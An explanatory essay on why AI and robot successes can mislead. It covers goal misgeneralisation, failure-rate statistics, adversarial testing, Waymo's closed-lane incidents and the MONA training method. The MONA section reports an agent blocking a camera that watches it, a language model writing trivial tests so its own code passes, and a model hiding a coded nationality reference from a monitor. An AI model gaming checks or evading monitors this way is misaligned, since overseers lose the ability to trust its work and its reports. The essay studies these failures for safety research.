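Move 37, from AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is the best-known real example. Players learn to make a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo made this one on the fifth. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. But anyone who knew how strong AlphaGo was had reason to raise their estimate of its chances after such a strange move, and AlphaGo won the game.

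The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, which is about outcomes rather than actions.

Side effects are also easier to rule out for a game program than for a robot. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky points out that a beginner can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A robot arm can knock over objects unrelated to its task.

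### The aim has to be known

Deep Blue's programmers could be confident of the result because they knew what the program was searching for, and the rules of chess define a win exactly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make the same point about Go in *MONA*, writing that Move 37 was very good, but only because the reward in Go is perfectly specified.

When the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be a good one that people had never discovered, or a bad one that has reached unfamiliar situations where the reward is inaccurate. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people can't always tell which, or even notice that they need to ask.

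Yudkowsky argues that more skill makes a good result more likely when the aim is known. A flawed reward reverses part of this argument, because more skill then only makes a high score more likely. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the larger networks scored well by stopping on the highway ramp, so an observer would have been wrong to trust them more for being more capable.

### One success, several possible aims

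It can be unclear what a policy is aiming for even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

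When the researchers moved the coin, the player still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin before. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, it occurs when a policy earns a low reward in new conditions and

*p*(behaviour | some goal) > *p*(behaviour | no goal)

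on average, meaning that the pursuit of some reward explains its behaviour better than an unoptimised policy would. "Aim" is shorthand here for the reward that best explains what a policy does.

More tests of the same kind can't reveal the problem. Write the odds that the player is after the coin, not the right-hand end, as

odds after a test = odds before × *p*(result | coin) / *p*(result | right-hand end)

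If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both aims predict the same result, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same even after a million levels. Moving the coin makes the predictions differ.

A success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, describes a trained player that got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline player. The trained player did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

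The aims can come apart in other ways too:

| Training | Changed test | What the player did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Open chests with keys, when keys are scarce | Keys are plentiful | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

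In the second row, it isn't even clear that the player was wrong, because nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the player much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the player to find it anywhere. But the designers have to think of varying the coin's position, and a real task has many details that never change in training.

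These are all video games, but robots can have the same problem. The simulated arm in Luo and colleagues' stacking task chose a cube mostly by its position, so it would have passed any test that always put the red cube in the same place. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) investigates whether a policy can avoid such mistakes by asking an expert for help in unfamiliar situations, though the policy would first have to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar.

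### What a run of successes establishes

Suppose a robot completes 200 trials without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. With *n* trials,

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

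| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures per day, at 500 jobs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 48 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | 0.8 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

A robot that succeeds in all 200 trials could still fail seven times a day, though its true failure rate may be far lower.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Jang and colleagues' fine-tuned models completed no task in 1,800 trials with blank, vague or nonsensical instructions, so their rate of completing a task under such instructions is probably below 0.17%. But the same models usually completed some other task when an instruction named an object that wasn't there.

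Trials that share a cause of failure provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the 200 trials took place in ten kitchens, 20 in each, and the robot either succeeds in every trial in a kitchen or fails in all of them. There are then only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the share of kitchens where the robot fails is 26%. Bora's push test had a similar fault, because it pushed every robot at the same point in its stride.

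Choosing which run to show weakens the evidence further. A robot that fails 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 200 jobs in a row. If its makers try 20 times, they have a 63% chance of getting at least one perfect run to show. Viewers can correct for this only if they know about all 20 attempts, in which case the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.5% to 2.9%.

### Searching for failures

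Random trials are a poor way to find rare failures. If a robot fails in one scene out of 10,000, 200 random trials have a 2% chance of including such a scene. Adversarial testing instead searches for scenes that make the robot fail.

*Adversarial Policies* (2020), by Adam Gleave and colleagues, is an early example with simulated bodies. They took humanoids that other researchers had trained by self-play and trained a new opponent against each one. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The new blocker won by collapsing on the floor in odd positions, and the runner often fell over without being blocked. The runner had beaten many ordinary opponents, but none of them had behaved like this. It did much better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it.

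*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, November 2026) applied the idea to robot policies that a language model writes as code. Engineers usually refine such code on a fixed set of scenes. One published method of this kind succeeded in only 45% of trials when the scenes changed.

Yoo and colleagues added a second language model as an adversary. It works in cycles:

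1. The adversary reads the policy's code and the records of earlier runs, and looks for a weakness. For example, the code may locate objects only once, at the start.
2. It builds a scene to exploit the weakness, such as one where an object moves halfway through, and checks that the policy fails.
3. The first model revises the code.
4. The software keeps the revision only if it does better on the new scene and no worse on any earlier one.

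The adversary gets a score for each scene, which guides its later choices. If *s*₀ is the policy's success rate on the scene at first and *s*₁ is its success rate two cycles later, the score is

(1 − *s*₀) × max(0, *s*₁ − *s*₀)

Three invented scenes show the effect:

| Scene | Success at first | Success later | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, but the code can improve | 20% | 90% | 0.56 |
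| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Already easy | 90% | 100% | 0.01 |

The adversary gains nothing by making the task impossible, unlike the one that pushed the one-legged hopper until it could no longer earn reward. With this training, three existing methods improved by 13.7% to 19.9% on changed scenes they had not practised on.

The adversary finds weaknesses easily because it can read the policy. Most policies in earlier sections are neural networks, and a tester has to infer their weaknesses from their behavior, as Gleave and colleagues did.

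Adversarial testing searches only for failures that the success condition can detect. If the condition is that the bowl ends up on the plate, a robot that puts it there but breaks a glass on the way still passes in every scene the adversary invents. It therefore helps with fragile skills more than with specification gaming. It also gives no overall failure rate, because the adversary selects difficult scenes.

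### Waymo's crash record and the closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest body of results for any robot that works among the public. Its cars plan their driving with large learned models. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo describes a separate safety system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo also uses another model, the Critic, to detect bad driving on the road and in simulation, because the driving system would otherwise risk evaluating its own performance.

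Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. According to the company's figures, they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) broadly supports this picture. It examined about 50 million of these miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The lower rate implies about 64 crashes over those miles. Chance would typically move that count by about eight, which is too little to explain the gap between the two rates.

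For the comparison, the researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). They then kept only crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that no such comparison is possible for other companies, because they don't publish how far their cars drive without a person.

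On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

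Waymo's cars had driven into closed freeway zones before. The company's July recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists six such entries in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo wrote that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It had updated the software on every affected car by the end of June.

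*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. The update may still have lowered the rate of incidents, but nobody can calculate that without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

Learned behaviour may or may not have caused these events. In the July filing, Waymo left the cause field blank and did not say whether a learned model or conventional software had made the mistake.

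The crash record and the freeway ban are consistent with each other. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars drove into closed construction lanes, so its crash statistics don't distinguish those cars from ones that stayed out. Anyone judging the cars only by their crashes would not have noticed the problem until one hit somebody.

An average over 270 million miles can also hide a problem on one kind of road. Waymo did not offer passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the cars' restriction to mapped urban roads as a limit of the data. Results also differ by city. In an earlier Waymo data release, the reduction in injury crashes ranged from 64% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

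Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles may have been driven by a system that no longer exists. An engineer who applied the rule of three strictly would have to restart the count after every update, and so could never demonstrate a low rate of serious crashes for a system that improves often. In practice, people assume a new version is about as safe as the old one, and they need other tests to justify that assumption.

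Waymo's school bus recall shows the risk of assuming that a software fix has worked. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo traced the fault, which let cars pass stopped school buses, to software released between August and November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

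### Approving steps instead of judging outcomes

An overseer could instead reward each step according to whether it seems like a good idea, without waiting for the result. Farquhar and colleagues developed a training method that does this, called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval).

Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by its return, which includes later rewards. MONA keeps only the immediate reward, *r*₀, and replaces the later ones with an approval score, *A*:

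*r*₀ + *A*

The overseer scores an action by estimating how much it will help later, without observing what the action led to.

One of their tests takes place in a small grid world where an agent pushes blocks. It is supposed to score with one block, but if it first blocks the camera that watches it, it can score twice. Invented numbers show how the two methods treat the first move:

| First move | Reward now | Later reward | Overseer's approval | Value in ordinary training | Value in MONA |
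|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block towards the goal | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Push a block in front of the camera | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ordinary training reinforces blocking the camera because of what it makes possible later, but MONA does not, because the overseer sees no reason to approve of the move. This holds even if the overseer doesn't recognise the move as cheating.

Approval is a kind of reward shaping, but unlike potential-based bonuses, it doesn't cancel out over a whole run. MONA optimizes each step's reward separately, so the overseer's approval determines which long-term plans the agent learns.

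The other two experiments each gave a language model a two-step task. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that its program could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

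In the other experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it, while a monitor checked the summary for mentions of the applicant's nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide a coded reference to the nationality in the summary, and MONA prevented this too.

Farquhar and colleagues report that MONA can work well even when the approval is noisy. But the cheating can return if approval depends on the outcome. MONA also can't prevent a cheat that takes only one step. The arm that flipped a Lego brick needed just one good push to start earning the height reward, so MONA would probably not have stopped it. It might have stopped the StarCraft agents from leaving their area, because leaving earned them reward only later.

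None of the three tests involved a robot, and applying MONA to one would require deciding what counts as a step. Nobody can rate 50 motor commands a second. A network trained on people's ratings could, but the policy might then exploit the network's errors. The overseer could instead approve longer actions, such as picking up a cup, but Farquhar and colleagues note that long steps are harder to judge.

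The main drawback is losing good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Experts took move 37 for a mistake, so an overseer who had rated AlphaGo's moves one at a time would have taught it not to play that move. The overseer of a six-legged robot would probably have marked it down for rolling onto its back, which is how the elbow-walk begins. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback for much more capable systems, but they don't recommend MONA for today's systems because the harm these can do is still limited.

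That advice seems right for most laboratory robots, where trying a strange gait carries little risk and a person can stop the test. It is less convincing for a robot working near people, where a single unexpected movement could injure someone.

### Warnings or ordinary bugs

Researchers disagree about what the robot cases imply for more capable systems. Dharna and colleagues, including Jeff Clune and Victoria Krakovna, see the cases as warnings. They argue that the same optimisation produces both discoveries and exploits, and that if AI can creatively get around its guardrails, "we cannot guarantee its safe deployment". Langosco and colleagues add that a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that merely fails.

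The other reading is that these are ordinary bugs, which engineers find by looking and then fix. This view is more common in practice than in published work because, as Lehman and colleagues noted, researchers tend to treat a gamed objective as a nuisance. Farquhar and colleagues write that developers handle most reward hacking today by "patching", where someone notices the bad behaviour and changes the reward. They don't endorse this as a long-term answer, because it works only when the overseer can detect the problem.

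Many of the robot cases fit the second reading well. Adding white lines to the scene fixed the false grasp, an extra penalty stopped Bora's humanoid from drifting, and a penalty for leaving the arena mostly stopped the endless running in hide-and-seek. In each case, a person could see from a video that something was wrong.

But people know about these cases only because somebody noticed them, so the cases can't show that undetected faults are rare. Some were also hard to detect. Robometer passed the usual checks while training an arm to open the wrong drawer, and Luo and colleagues found the problem by measuring each drawer's position. Noticing a fault doesn't guarantee a fix either, as Waymo's repeated entries into closed lanes show, whatever their cause.

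The strongest evidence for the warning comes from experiments that varied the learner's ability, such as those by Pan and colleagues. These experiments show that new faults can appear as learners improve, but they don't show that people will be unable to see those faults. Someone watching the traffic simulation, for example, would have spotted the car parked on the ramp.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people will still recognise bad behaviour in policies much better than today's. A robot's movements are visible, which makes them easier to check than a long computer program, but people may not know what a good movement looks like in a task that no person can do. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults in policies of increasing ability and counting how many faults observers find.
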